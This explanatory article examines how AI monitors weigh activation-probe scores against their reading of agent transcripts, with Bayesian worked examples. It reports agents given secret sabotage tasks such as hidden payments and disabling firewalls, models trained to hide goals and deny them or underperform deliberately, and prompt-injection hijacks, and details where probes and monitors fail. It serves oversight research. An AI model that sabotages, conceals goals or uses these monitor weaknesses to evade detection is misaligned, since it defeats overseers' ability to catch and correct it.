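# How AI monitors weigh detector scores against their own reading of a transcript

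## What does a monitor have in front of it when it is given a probe score?

A language model working as an agent goes through a task in steps. It writes a message, calls a tool such as a command line or a banking interface, reads the result and carries on. It may also do things its user never asked for. To catch this, developers give a second language model, the monitor, the transcript, a text record of the agent's instructions, messages and actions. The monitor judges how likely the transcript is to contain a given kind of misbehaviour.

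A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property from a language model's activations, the large arrays of numbers the model computes while it processes text. The property might be that the model is lying, or that a conversation could end in serious harm. Researchers first used probes to find out which information a network holds at which layer. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers have since turned them into safety monitors, which are attractive because the model computes its activations anyway and reading them takes little extra computation.

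A developer can use both a probe and a monitor, and can show the probe's score to the monitor. The monitor then has two pieces of evidence about the same transcript, its own reading and the probe's score, and they may conflict. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a case from experiments at the research organisation FAR.AI in which a user back from a holiday in Cabo asks an agent to send friends the money owed to them. At step 32 the agent schedules a payment of 5,000 with the subject line "Cabo trip - resort fees". To illustrate with invented scores, suppose a monitor gives this payment 35 on a suspicion scale from 0 to 100, because the payee is not obviously one of the friends but holidays do produce resort bills. Suppose the probe gives the step a score that only one harmless step in a hundred reaches. Whether the monitor should then move to 40 or to 90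 depends on how the two scores are produced and whether they tend to be wrong on the same transcripts. The same considerations determine whether a monitor that found the payment alarming should lower its score when the probe's score is low.

### From transcript to suspicion score

Hollinsworth and colleagues send their monitors one request per step. Each request starts with a system prompt explaining that the monitor oversees an autonomous agent. The user's task follows, then every earlier message, tool call and tool result, and finally the message and tool call under review. The request leaves out the result of the call under review, the agent's private reasoning and the agent's own system prompt. The monitor writes a free-text assessment that ends with a number from 0 to 100, which a program extracts.

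Nothing in this procedure makes a score of 70 mean a 70% chance of sabotage, and different models use the scale differently. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol gave many harmless steps a score of 100. Its provider blocked some other requests, and the researchers counted those as 100 too. As a result, no threshold could get its false alarm rate as low as 1% on runs by two of the three main agents in one benchmark.

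A monitor can provide a score without writing out a number. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) showed language models a text with two possible continuations, one judging the situation high-stakes and the other low-stakes. They then converted the likelihoods each model assigned to the continuations into a probability.

### From activations to a probe score

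For every token (a word or piece of a word), and at every layer, a language model computes a vector with several thousand entries. To train a linear probe, researchers run labelled texts through the model, record the vectors at a chosen layer and fit one weight per entry, so that the weighted sum comes out high on texts with the property and low on the others. The score of a token with activation vector h is

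s = w · h + b

where w holds the learned weights and b is a constant. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far along that direction the token lies. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), then squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. With vectors of only two entries, weights of (2, −1), a constant of −0.5 and an activation of (1.0, 0.3) give s = 1.2, which the logistic function turns into 0.77.

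A transcript has thousands of tokens, so their scores have to be reduced to one. If five tokens score 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.2, their mean is 0.3 and their maximum is 0.9. With a threshold of 0.5, only the maximum raises an alarm. *GateWatch* (Spanioli and David, 2026) notes that averaging can hide a brief signal. The maximum, however, depends entirely on the highest-scoring token. When McKenzie and colleagues compared six methods, the plain mean and two weighted averages did best, and the score of the last token alone did badly. Their explanation is that the stakes of a conversation usually depend on all of it.

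After each step, Hollinsworth and colleagues append a question to the transcript, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?", followed by a ready-made answer. They score the activations once with the answer "No." and once with "Yes.", then subtract one score from the other. For their linear probe, the difference ranges from −1 to 1, so a monitor would be wrong to read 0.4 as a 40% chance of sabotage.

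### Measures of accuracy

Suppose a detector scores 1,000 harmless transcripts and 100 bad ones, and flags 10 of the harmless ones and 60 of the bad ones. Its false-positive rate is 1% (10 of 1,000) and its recall is 60% (60 of 100). Lowering the threshold for flagging a transcript can only raise these rates or leave them unchanged.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly drawn bad transcript scores higher than a randomly drawn good one, with ties counting as half. If two bad transcripts score 0.9 and 0.4 and three good ones score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, the bad transcript scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

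If a detector is calibrated, eight in ten of the transcripts it scores at 0.8 are bad. Halving every score would ruin the calibration but leave the AUROC unchanged, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. The high-stakes probes ranked transcripts well, with a mean AUROC above 0.91 across six outside datasets, but McKenzie and colleagues report that the probes consistently underestimated the stakes.

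A monitor with a good AUROC can also make a useless alarm. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested whether activation monitors could predict if an agent would carry out a malicious instruction planted in a tool result it had just read. The agent was built on the small model Qwen2.5-7B. One monitor reached an AUROC of 0.92, but at a threshold chosen for 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed at least once in ten attempts. Two others, with thresholds chosen for 10% false alarms, had actual rates of 18.7% and 20.0%. The sample is small, just short of the 40 cases Gao had set beforehand as the minimum, but the underlying arithmetic applies generally. AUROC averages over all thresholds, most of which nobody would use. Repeated checks also raise the chance of a false alarm. With a 5% false-positive rate per check, ten independent checks of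 one harmless task give a 40% chance of at least one false alarm, and the Cabo agent was already at step 32.

### How the two compare on the same transcripts

*Telling FIBS* has the most extensive recent side-by-side results. Hollinsworth and colleagues assembled 163,016 transcripts labelled for whether they contain a statement that the model believes to be false, and trained their probes on 152,980 of them. They then applied the probes unchanged to agents with a secret side task. They used 14 scenarios, such as the Cabo payments, from the sabotage benchmark SHADE-Arena, with 25 honest and 25 sabotaging runs of each. In BashArena, the agents worked on 628 system administration and programming tasks, with side tasks that included leaking passwords and disabling a firewall. A detector had to flag every step from the first act of sabotage onwards.

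On SHADE-Arena, the best probe reached an AUROC of 98.7%, compared with 97.7% for the strongest text monitor. The table compares EFC, a probe that pools information from six layers and many tokens, with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 reading the text of the same BashArena steps.

| Agent | AUROC, Haiku 5.5 | AUROC, EFC probe | Recall at 1% false positives, Haiku 5.5 | Recall at 1% false positives, EFC probe |
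|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 0.976 | 0.980 | 35% | 73% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0.967 | 0.972 | 51% | 66% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.967 | 0.991 | 48% | 92% |

In the first row, the AUROCs differ by less than half a percentage point, but the probe catches twice as many bad steps as the monitor. The choice of probe matters as much as the choice between probe and monitor. On Kimi K3's SHADE-Arena runs, the plain linear probe caught 16% of the bad steps at the same false-positive rate, while the EFC probe caught 65%, matching GPT-6.1 Sol reading the text.

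The researchers set each threshold on the same steps they then evaluated, so the 1% holds by construction, and Gao's results show how far a threshold can drift on new data. The agents sabotaged because their system prompt told them to. They had that prompt when they acted, but the text monitors never saw it, so part of the gap may come from differences in the information available to each detector. No monitor here saw a probe score, so the comparison directly tests how good each source is by itself and gives only indirect evidence of what a monitor could do with both.

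### What a probe can register that the text does not show

Hollinsworth and colleagues divide knowing falsehoods into two kinds. A contextual falsehood is one that clear evidence in the context contradicts, as when a tool returns an error and the model reports success. Anyone who reads the whole context can catch it. Catching an introspective falsehood requires further knowledge about the model. For example, a model that lies by denying a hidden goal can use the same words as a model that honestly denies having one.

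To test this second sort, the researchers used eight versions of Qwen3.6-27B, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and to deny it. They trained one of the eight themselves. It steered customers on an "enterprise" plan towards a fictional cloud provider and behaved normally with customers on a free plan. The probe separated this model's false denials to enterprise customers from its honest denials of other goals with an AUROC of 99.7%, and caught 94% of the false denials at a 2% false-positive rate. It flagged only 2% of the same denials under the free plan, where the model had no such goal to act on. The probe's AUROC was between 90% and 99.7% on five of the eight versions, 81% and 83% on two others, and 63% on one trained to answer mathematics questions wrongly on purpose.

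These results are good evidence that access to the model can supply information the transcript leaves out. They are weaker evidence for probes in particular, because a much simpler method had a median AUROC of 91.3% over the eight, against 90.8% for the probe. That method asks the model whether it answered truthfully and compares the probabilities the model gives to the two possible replies.

The Cabo payment falls between the two kinds. A reader with the full context could tell that it was part of the side task, because this was in the agent's system prompt, but the monitor had only part of that context. How much a text reader misses can also depend on how much the agent writes. For Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, 125 to 423 of the 628 BashArena runs per side task had phrases such as "side task" or "penetration test" in the visible text or tool calls, compared with 8 to 24 for Kimi K3.

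A model's activations follow mechanically from its input, so for a given model, as Gao proves, they hold no information about the outcome that the complete input lacks. A probe therefore adds nothing for a reader who sees the whole input and can extract from it everything that bears on the outcome. Real monitors see only part of the input and reason imperfectly, so the proof does not rule out that a probe could help them. It is still a reason for caution about assuming that a probe reveals something the text does not, and an experiment by Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, supports that caution. They trained detectors to predict whether a hint from the user had changed a model's answer. Some detectors read the activations from the original run, and others read the same model's activations on a paraphrase of the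 conversation or on the same text in a different format. On Qwen3-14B, the AUROC was 0.96 with the original activations, 0.95 with the reformatted text and 0.88 with the paraphrase. Over all the models and tasks, the original run beat the best substitute by at most 0.014, though the gap was often larger on the subset of cases where rewording the question changed the model's behaviour. Much of what an activation-based detector picks up can therefore be recovered from the text, which affects how much a monitor that has already read the text should change its judgement when it sees the score.

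### What a monitor can understand that a probe mistakes for danger

The high-stakes probes of McKenzie and colleagues use activations from one middle layer of Llama-3.3-70B. They were trained on about 8,000 synthetic examples, filtered to remove those that relied too heavily on telltale words, but such words still affected their scores. In one message, somebody had gone out through "emergency exit doors" to collect a food delivery and wondered whether that was very wrong. A probe classed the message as high-stakes, but classed it as low-stakes once the word "emergency" was removed. Serious content also scored lower when it came with jokes, respectable vocabulary (a request about "responsible money laundering") or harmless surroundings (a request for instructions on harassing people that followed one for a three-day Barcelona itinerary). These examples come from about a hundred prompts written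 by hand to make the probe fail, so they show that these failures happen but not how often. A monitor that reads for meaning should find most of these prompts easy.

Deception probes fail in similar ways. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) caught 95% to 99% of Llama-3.3-70B's deceptive responses with a threshold that gave 1% false positives on ordinary chat unrelated to deception. Apollo Research, the safety organisation behind the study, reports in *All Science Papers*, a summary of its work, that the probe also fired when the model honestly confessed to an earlier deception. In other transcripts, the token scores looked sensible but their mean was wrong.

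A probe can also fail on kinds of deception it wasn't trained on. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, found that matching probes to specific types of deception could in principle raise the AUROC by 0.108, against 0.032 for the best single probe. Probes on small models do worse still. *Cross dataset transfer evaluation of deception probes* tested five models of 1 to 9 billion parameters. The probes scored between 0.88 and 0.91 on held-out examples from their own dataset but averaged 0.468 on other datasets, which is no better than guessing. The larger probes and models in *Telling FIBS* transferred far better, so these results don't hold for all probes. But a monitor given a "deception score" can't tell from the number alone whether the detector behind it works.

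Context matters in the agent benchmarks too. In 610 of the 628 BashArena tasks, the agent can reach a database server only after adding it to a firewall's list of permitted addresses. Honest agents routinely change that list, and some switch the firewall off while debugging and then restore it. Disabling the firewall is also one of the sabotage tasks. Whether a command is sabotage therefore depends on the user's request, which is typically about 5,000 characters long. A monitor can check the command against that request point by point.

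### Selecting transcripts and informing the reviewer

Probes can serve at two points in a monitoring system, and each point needs a different kind of probe. A first-stage probe runs on every transcript and picks out those that a more compute-intensive monitor should read. It has to use little computation and miss few of those transcripts, but it can raise some false alarms, since they only add extra reading. The high-stakes probes suit this role. At a 1% false-positive rate, the best of them caught 43% of high-stakes cases and the best language-model monitor caught 55%, which is too few for either to be used alone. But the probes needed about a millionth of the computation, and they caught many more cases at false-positive rates of 20% to 40%.

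A second-stage probe runs only on the selected transcripts, and its output goes to the monitor that reviews them. For example, it might mark individual sentences as likely lies. Recall at a fixed false-positive rate is the natural measure for a filter, but it is a poor measure of whether a probe helps a monitor. In a July 2025 workshop paper, *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts*, Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim therefore proposed judging deception probes by how much they improve a monitor that otherwise has only the text. By that standard, a mediocre probe that catches what the monitor misses is more useful than a very accurate one that only repeats what the monitor can already see.

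A probe can also make a reviewer less accurate if the reviewer anchors on the score and lets it override a sound reading of the text. The reviewer may also count the same evidence twice. If a first-stage probe flagged the transcript for its high score, a second probe trained on similar data will tend to score it high for the same reasons. Two proposed remedies, both still untested, are to train the reviewer to allow for this overlap or to show it only relative information, such as which sentences score above or below the transcript's own average. With the Cabo transcript, relative scores would point the reviewer to the steps that deserve a second look without repeating the high overall score that triggered the review.

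## How much should the score change the monitor's judgement?

Bayes' rule determines how much a piece of evidence should change a probability, so it sets the standard for how a monitor should use a probe score. A monitor over-relies on the score if it changes its probability by more than the rule warrants, and under-relies on it if it changes its probability by less. The rule is simple, but the numbers it needs are hard to estimate: the base rate, the accuracy of the probe, and how much the probe and the monitor react to the same things.

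### Multiplying odds

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, so a probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 1 to 4. In terms of odds, Bayes' rule is a multiplication:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more often the evidence occurs on bad transcripts than on harmless ones. For a flag from a probe, it is the recall divided by the false-positive rate.

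Suppose that 1% of an agent's transcripts contain sabotage, and that a probe flags 80% of those and 2% of the harmless ones. A flag then has a likelihood ratio of 80/2 = 40, so it raises the odds of sabotage from 1:99 to 40:99, a probability of 29%. In 10,000 transcripts, the probe would flag 80 of the 100 that contain sabotage and 198 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so 80 of the 278 flagged transcripts, or 29%, would contain sabotage. Many people would guess closer to 80%. Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) recount in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* that even physicians make this mistake with screening tests.

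The monitor also reads the transcript. Suppose half of the bad transcripts and a tenth of the harmless ones look suspicious to it, so that a suspicious reading has a likelihood ratio of 5. If the reading and the flag are independent, meaning that flagged transcripts look suspicious as often as unflagged ones both among bad transcripts and among harmless ones, a suspicious reading of a flagged transcript raises the odds that it is bad to 200 to 99, a probability of 67%.

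A ratio of 5 is realistic for a text monitor. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026) tested AlignmentCheck, a published prompt for having a language model judge whether an agent's latest action serves a goal the user never set. With Llama 3.3 70B as the monitor, AlignmentCheck flagged 90.0% of hijacked runs and 17.3% of benign ones on the AgentDojo benchmark, a ratio of 5.2. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, the rates were 88.3% and 3.8%, a ratio of 23.

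The base rate is harder to estimate. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for predicting unethical actions, assumes 8%, using the rate of malicious user queries as the closest available proxy. Real deployments may see far less misbehaviour. According to the technology news site IT Brief UK, OpenAI monitored tens of millions of internal coding trajectories over five months, and about 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many from deliberate tests by staff. None triggered the highest level. That is at most about one alert in 10,000 trajectories, not counting any misbehaviour the monitor missed. The same flag and suspicious reading give a 67% probability of misbehaviour at a base rate of 1%, 95% at 8%, and 2% at one in 10,000.

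A detector's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, depends on how common positive cases are, and a developer who reports only precision hides this. One detector in *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) had an average precision of 95.5% on two pools in which 100% and 82% of the cases were positive. On a third pool, where 10.5% were positive, its precision was 18.3%, close to the 17.7% predicted using Bayes' rule. A detector of agent failures in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) combines a signal from the model's internals with the text, much as a monitor with a probe score would. Its precision was at least 97% on test runs of which 87% were failures. At the same 63% recall and 10% false-positive rate, its precision would be 25% if one run in twenty failed and 6% if one in a hundred did.

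### Adding log-odds

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into an addition:

log-odds after = log-odds before + log(ratio of the flag) + log(ratio of the reading)

With natural logarithms, the worked example becomes −4.6 + 3.7 + 1.6 = 0.7, and the logistic function converts 0.7 back into 67%.

On this scale, a flag from the example probe always adds 3.7. On the probability scale, its effect depends on the starting estimate. It raises 0.01% to 0.4%, 1% to 29%, and 50% to 98%. A monitor that adds a fixed number of percentage points for every flag, such as 20, will therefore be wrong for nearly every starting estimate.

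Log-odds also provide a unit for measuring how much the monitor relies on the flag. In the example, the monitor should report 4.8% from its reading alone, and the flag should raise that to 67%. If the monitor moves only to 24%, it has added 1.8 to its log-odds and given the flag half its proper weight. If it moves to 99%, it has given the flag about twice its proper weight. A language model may not combine evidence by adding log-odds, but its answers should match the result of doing so when the evidence is independent.

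### Counting a flag twice

Suppose the probe now acts as a filter, and only the 278 flagged transcripts reach the monitor. Sabotage occurs in 29% of them, so the monitor's prior should be 29%. Every transcript in this queue is flagged, whether or not it contains sabotage, so within the queue the flag has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change the monitor's estimate.

The prompt has to make clear which population the base rate describes. If it gives the 29% figure and then mentions that the probe flagged this transcript, the monitor may easily multiply the odds by 40 again and arrive at 94%. A suspicious reading would then raise its estimate to 99%, when the right answer is still 67%. A monitor that assumes sabotage occurs in 1% of the transcripts it receives, and doesn't know that a probe selected them, will make the opposite mistake and report 4.8% after a suspicious reading.

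The probe can still give the monitor information about flagged transcripts if it reports the score itself, not just that the score crossed a threshold. Suppose the 278 flagged transcripts fall into two bands as follows.

| Probe score | Bad transcripts | Harmless transcripts | Share that is bad | Likelihood ratio within the flagged queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, upper band | 50 | 50 | 50% | 2.5 |
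| Flagged, lower band | 30 | 148 | 17% | 0.5 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,702 | 0.2% | not in the queue |

Starting from 29%, the monitor should raise its estimate to 50% for a score in the upper band and lower it to 17% for one in the lower band. Within the queue, a lower-band score is mild evidence that a transcript is harmless, though it may look high to a monitor that sees it in isolation, since only 2% of harmless transcripts score that high.

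### When the probe and the monitor notice the same things

The figure of 67% relied on independence, and a probe and a text monitor will rarely be independent. Both may react to an alarming word or an unusual command. In full, the rule for combining them is

odds after both = base-rate odds × ratio of the reading × P(score | bad, reading) / P(score | harmless, reading)

The last factor is how much weight the score should get. It compares how often the score occurs on bad and harmless transcripts *that look like this one to the monitor*. If the score only reflects what the monitor has already noticed, the factor is 1. The extreme case is a monitor that reads the complete input perfectly, for which Gao proves that activations add nothing.

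A small correlation is enough to make a large difference. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, set out how often two detectors with error rates p₁ and p₂ make the same mistake:

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. Two detectors that err 10% and 5% of the time are both wrong in 0.5% of cases if their errors are independent, and in up to 5% if they overlap as much as possible.

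In the running example, the probe wrongly flags 2% of harmless transcripts and the monitor finds 10% of them suspicious. If these errors are uncorrelated, both occur on 0.2% of harmless transcripts. With a correlation of 0.1, both occur on 0.62%, so 31% of the flagged harmless transcripts also look suspicious, up from 10%. If half of the flagged bad transcripts still look suspicious, the monitor's suspicion multiplies the odds that a flagged transcript is bad by 50/31 = 1.6 instead of 5. The probability that a flagged, suspicious-looking transcript is bad is then 39% instead of 67%.

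Gorbett and colleagues measured higher correlations than that. They compared pairs drawn from 15 open-weight models on the same factual claims. The correlation between two models' errors was 0.28 when probes on their activations judged the claims and 0.25 when the models answered in writing. In the example, a correlation of 0.28 would make a suspicious reading more common among the flagged harmless transcripts than among the flagged bad ones, so agreement between the detector and the monitor should not raise the probability that a transcript is bad. This is an extrapolation, because the study compared probes with probes and text with text, on short claims rather than agent transcripts. The correlation between a probe and a monitor reading the text could be lower. McKenzie and colleagues likewise expect their own combinations of probe and monitor to help as long as the errors of the two are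 sufficiently uncorrelated.

Choosing a monitor from a different model family only partly protects against shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer share more errors, but also that accurate models share more errors than weak ones. In experiments by Gorbett and colleagues, pairing models across families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 with one type of probe, but the share of false claims that both probes accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

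The monitor can also recognise some kinds of overlap. A probe that reacts to the word "emergency", as the high-stakes probe did, might flag 40% of harmless messages containing it instead of 2%. The flag would then have a ratio of about 2 for those messages, and a monitor that sees the word would be right to discount it heavily. But the monitor has to base the discount on how often the probe misfires on that kind of text. It can find an innocent explanation for almost any transcript, and if that alone is enough to dismiss the flag, the probe won't help with the transcripts that fool the monitor.

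### Why a score of 0.8 is not an 80% probability

So far the probe has come with known error rates, but in practice a monitor may receive only a number on an unfamiliar scale. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) sets separate thresholds for probes and language models and leaves each score in its own units. The scores in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) are in standard deviations, so a score of 3 is three standard deviations above the average for normal messages.

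A score of 3 on that scale is unusual for a harmless message, but the likelihood ratio also depends on how often bad messages score as high. That rate was also missing for the Cabo payment, whose score only one harmless step in a hundred reaches. On Kimi K3's SHADE-Arena runs, reaching such a score would have a likelihood ratio of 16 for the linear probe and 65 for the EFC probe. The monitor's own score of 35 is just as ambiguous. If it meant a probability of 35%, independent evidence with a ratio of 16 would raise that to 90%. If it only meant that the transcript looked suspicious, with a ratio of 5, and one step in a hundred were bad, the same evidence would raise the probability from 4.8% to 45%.

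A detector score between 0 and 1 is often not an accurate probability. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, trained probes on four small models to tell correct from incorrect answers to medical questions. The probes ranked answers fairly well, with an average AUROC of 0.775 on textbook-style text. But the probabilities they gave differed from how often they were right by an average of 34 percentage points.

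A standard correction, Platt scaling, stretches and shifts the score on the log-odds scale. As *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) writes it,

calibrated probability = σ(a · logit(p) + b)

where p is the raw score, logit(p) its log-odds, σ the logistic function, and a and b two numbers fitted to labelled examples. With a = 0.5 and b = −2, a raw 0.8 becomes 0.21. A score that is already calibrated passes through unchanged, with a = 1 and b = 0. Platt scaling reduced the average gap in the study by Mishra and colleagues to 13.5 points, which is a large improvement but still far from good calibration.

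Even a perfectly calibrated score depends on the base rate of the examples used to calibrate it. Suppose a developer calibrates a probe on a set in which half of the transcripts are bad, and 80% of the transcripts scoring 0.8 are bad. A score of 0.8 then raises the odds that a transcript is bad from even to 4 to 1, so it has a likelihood ratio of 4. In a deployment where 1% of transcripts are bad, the same score means odds of 4 to 99, or a probability of about 4%. A monitor that reads the score as 80% overestimates the probability by a factor of about twenty.

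### What a low score is worth

The absence of a flag is also evidence. The example probe leaves 20% of bad transcripts and 98% of harmless ones unflagged, a likelihood ratio of about 0.2, so the absence of a flag lowers the probability from 1% to 0.2%. If the monitor finds the transcript suspicious, with a likelihood ratio of 5, the two almost cancel and the probability returns to about 1%, so in this case the monitor would be right to override its suspicion.

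Silence from a less sensitive probe is weaker evidence that a step is harmless. The linear probe that caught 16% of bad steps with 1% false positives gives strong evidence when it fires, with a likelihood ratio of 16. At the same threshold, it misses 84% of bad steps and passes 99% of harmless ones, so its silence has a ratio of 0.85 and should barely change the monitor's judgement. A monitor that knows only that the probe is "good" or "weak" cannot work out either ratio.

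Very low scores are especially easy to misread. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tested released detectors of prompt injection, the planting of instructions in text that a model will read. These detectors are separate text classifiers, not probes, but their scores pose the same problem. For Prompt-Guard-2 with 86 million parameters, the threshold that flagged 1% of harmless prompts was just 0.004, and 53% of real attacks scored below it. A score under 0.004 therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.53/0.99 and should only cut the odds of an attack roughly in half. A monitor that read the score as a probability would all but rule out an attack.

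Biswas emphasises that, in every setting tested, the attacks each detector missed had average scores between 0 and 0.01, indicating near-certainty that there was no attack. This is partly because the three released detectors had thresholds below 0.03, so any attack they missed had to score close to zero. Such low scores could still mislead a monitor that sees them and takes them as an assurance of safety.

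### When the population changes

A flag's likelihood ratio depends on the detector, its threshold and the population it is applied to. Biswas set each detector's threshold using direct injections, where the prompt contains only the attack, and kept that threshold for other kinds of attack. Dividing the detection rate in each setting by the false-positive rate in that setting gives the flag's likelihood ratio there.

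| Kind of attack | ProtectAI-v2 | Prompt-Guard-2 (86M) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct injection | 45 | 47 |
| Jailbreak prompt | 66 | 6 |
| Scam or misinformation planted in a document | 0.9 | 5 |
| Instruction planted in a document that changes the task | 0.8 | 2 |

On the documents, ProtectAI-v2 flagged harmless text slightly more often than attacks. A monitor that had learned to multiply the odds of an attack by 45 after a flag would greatly overestimate those odds, and it could not detect the change from the flag itself.

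Length alone can make a probe's scores much less informative. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues trained a linear probe on short prompts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. It missed 13.7% of short attacks and 99.1% of attacks embedded in very long prompts. Its false-positive rate was about 1% on short prompts and 0.5% on long ones, so a flag had a likelihood ratio of 82 on short prompts and 1.7 on long ones. A low score on a long prompt had a ratio of almost exactly 1, so it was almost no evidence that the prompt was harmless. Long agent transcripts could pose a similar problem for a probe that averages over tokens.

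The monitor's own reading is no more stable. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had a ratio of 23 on AgentDojo but only 2.8 on AgentDrift, the other benchmark that Abbasi and colleagues used. Part of the difference may come from AgentDrift's harmless cases, some of which are "hard negatives", benign runs that resemble attacks. A simple detector trained on that benchmark flagged 77% of attacked runs, 12% of ordinary benign runs and 39% of hard negatives, so a flag had a ratio of 6.5 against ordinary runs and 2 against hard ones. A filter tends to send the monitor the harmless transcripts that look most like bad ones. Ratios measured on all traffic will therefore usually be too high for the monitor's queue, and a developer has to estimate them from labelled transcripts in that queue.

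### From a probability to a decision

A probability of 29% is not by itself a reason to escalate a transcript to a human or to leave it alone. Suppose a review costs r, a missed case of sabotage costs L, and a review always catches the sabotage. Escalation is worthwhile when the expected loss exceeds the cost of the review:

p · L > r, or p > r/L

If missing a case is twenty times as bad as doing a review, a review is justified when the probability of a case is above 5%. In the running example, a flag alone (29%) meets this threshold, while a suspicious reading alone (4.8%) falls just short. Stopping the agent mid-task is more disruptive than having somebody read a transcript, so it might require a probability of 50%. A flag together with an independent suspicious reading (67%) would then be enough to stop the agent. A flag alone would not, but a monitor that counted the flag twice would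 reach 94% and stop the agent anyway.

A monitor's answers are hard to interpret if they mix how likely sabotage is with how bad it would be. If a monitor reports 70 because sabotage would be disastrous, even though it rates sabotage as unlikely, nobody can tell whether it gave the probe's score too much weight. Asking the monitor for a probability and weighing the consequences afterwards avoids this problem.

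Developers can also take into account how bad each kind of error is when they set a threshold. For the probes on Gemini, Kramár and colleagues gave the false-positive rate on ordinary prompts ten times the weight of the miss rate. Because these weights apply to rates and harmless prompts far outnumber attacks, a single miss can still count for more than a single false alarm. If 1% of prompts were attacks, there would be 99 harmless prompts for every attack, and the weights would treat each miss as about ten times as bad as each false alarm.

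When the harm from each kind of error is hard to quantify, Gao suggests setting a limit on the false-alarm rate and catching as many bad cases as possible within it. Reviewers with time for fifty transcripts a day face a similar constraint, and they need only the fifty most suspicious. The base rate doesn't affect which fifty they choose, since it shifts the log-odds of every transcript by the same amount. The weight given to the score still matters, because it determines whether a transcript with a high score and an innocent reading ranks above one with a low score and a suspicious reading.

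## Do AI overseers make good use of signals from inside a model?

Parrack and colleagues argued for testing whether a monitor judges transcripts better when its prompt includes a probe's numeric score, but few researchers have done so. More have given language models other information from a model's activations, such as lists of active features or descriptions in plain English. These studies are the closest evidence on how a monitor would treat a probe's score, though they are indirect.

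The overseers in these studies, language models that judge or investigate another model, often gained little or nothing from seeing its internal signals. This doesn't show that they used the signals badly, because the signals may have added nothing to the text they already had. In that case, they were right to leave their judgement unchanged. Alternatively, they may have ignored signals that would have helped, or acted on them but misunderstood them. A developer who doesn't know which happened might spend months improving a detector when the problem is the monitor's prompt, or keep rewriting the prompt when the detector adds no new information.

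### Tools that find evidence and agents that miss it

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 language models with hidden behaviours so that they could compare tools for investigating models. They trained each model from Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering every user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or hardcoding the answers to impossible programming problems. They made four models for each behaviour. Two learned it from example conversations and two from invented documents that described it. The researchers then trained all four not to confess to the behaviour, one model in each pair more strongly than the other.

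The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model and set the model's system prompt, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it listed ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them matched the hidden behaviour. The researchers ran every combination of model and configuration 16 times.

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone and 58.0% with the best tool, which used no activations. With that tool, a helper model wrote up to 100 varied openings of documents, the model under investigation continued them, and the agent read the results. The five tools that read or altered activations did less well. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession, but lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8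 percentage points on models with the stronger training.

Results on a single model could be much better than these averages. Some models were sceptical of AI regulation whenever a conversation turned to specific legislation. On one of these, the agent succeeded once in 16 runs with chat alone and 8 times with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks an activation down into features with short labels. The agent did better because it saw features about AI governance and then asked about policy.

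Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent. They put a tool's whole output into one prompt and asked Haiku 4.5 for ten guesses about the behaviour. Separately, they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 the true behaviour and asked whether individual outputs pointed to it. Some tools that did well on these tests did not help the agent. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and explore three explanations for it.

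Agents leave good tools unused. In two thirds of runs, agents that could have the model continue a piece of raw text never did so. The automated version of this tool reliably exposed certain behaviours in the document-trained models, but agents that had to write the opening text themselves found those behaviours in only about 15% of runs. Agents also used tools poorly. Prefilling lets an agent write the first words of the model's reply, which can push the model into an admission, but agents often chose words the model would probably have said anyway.

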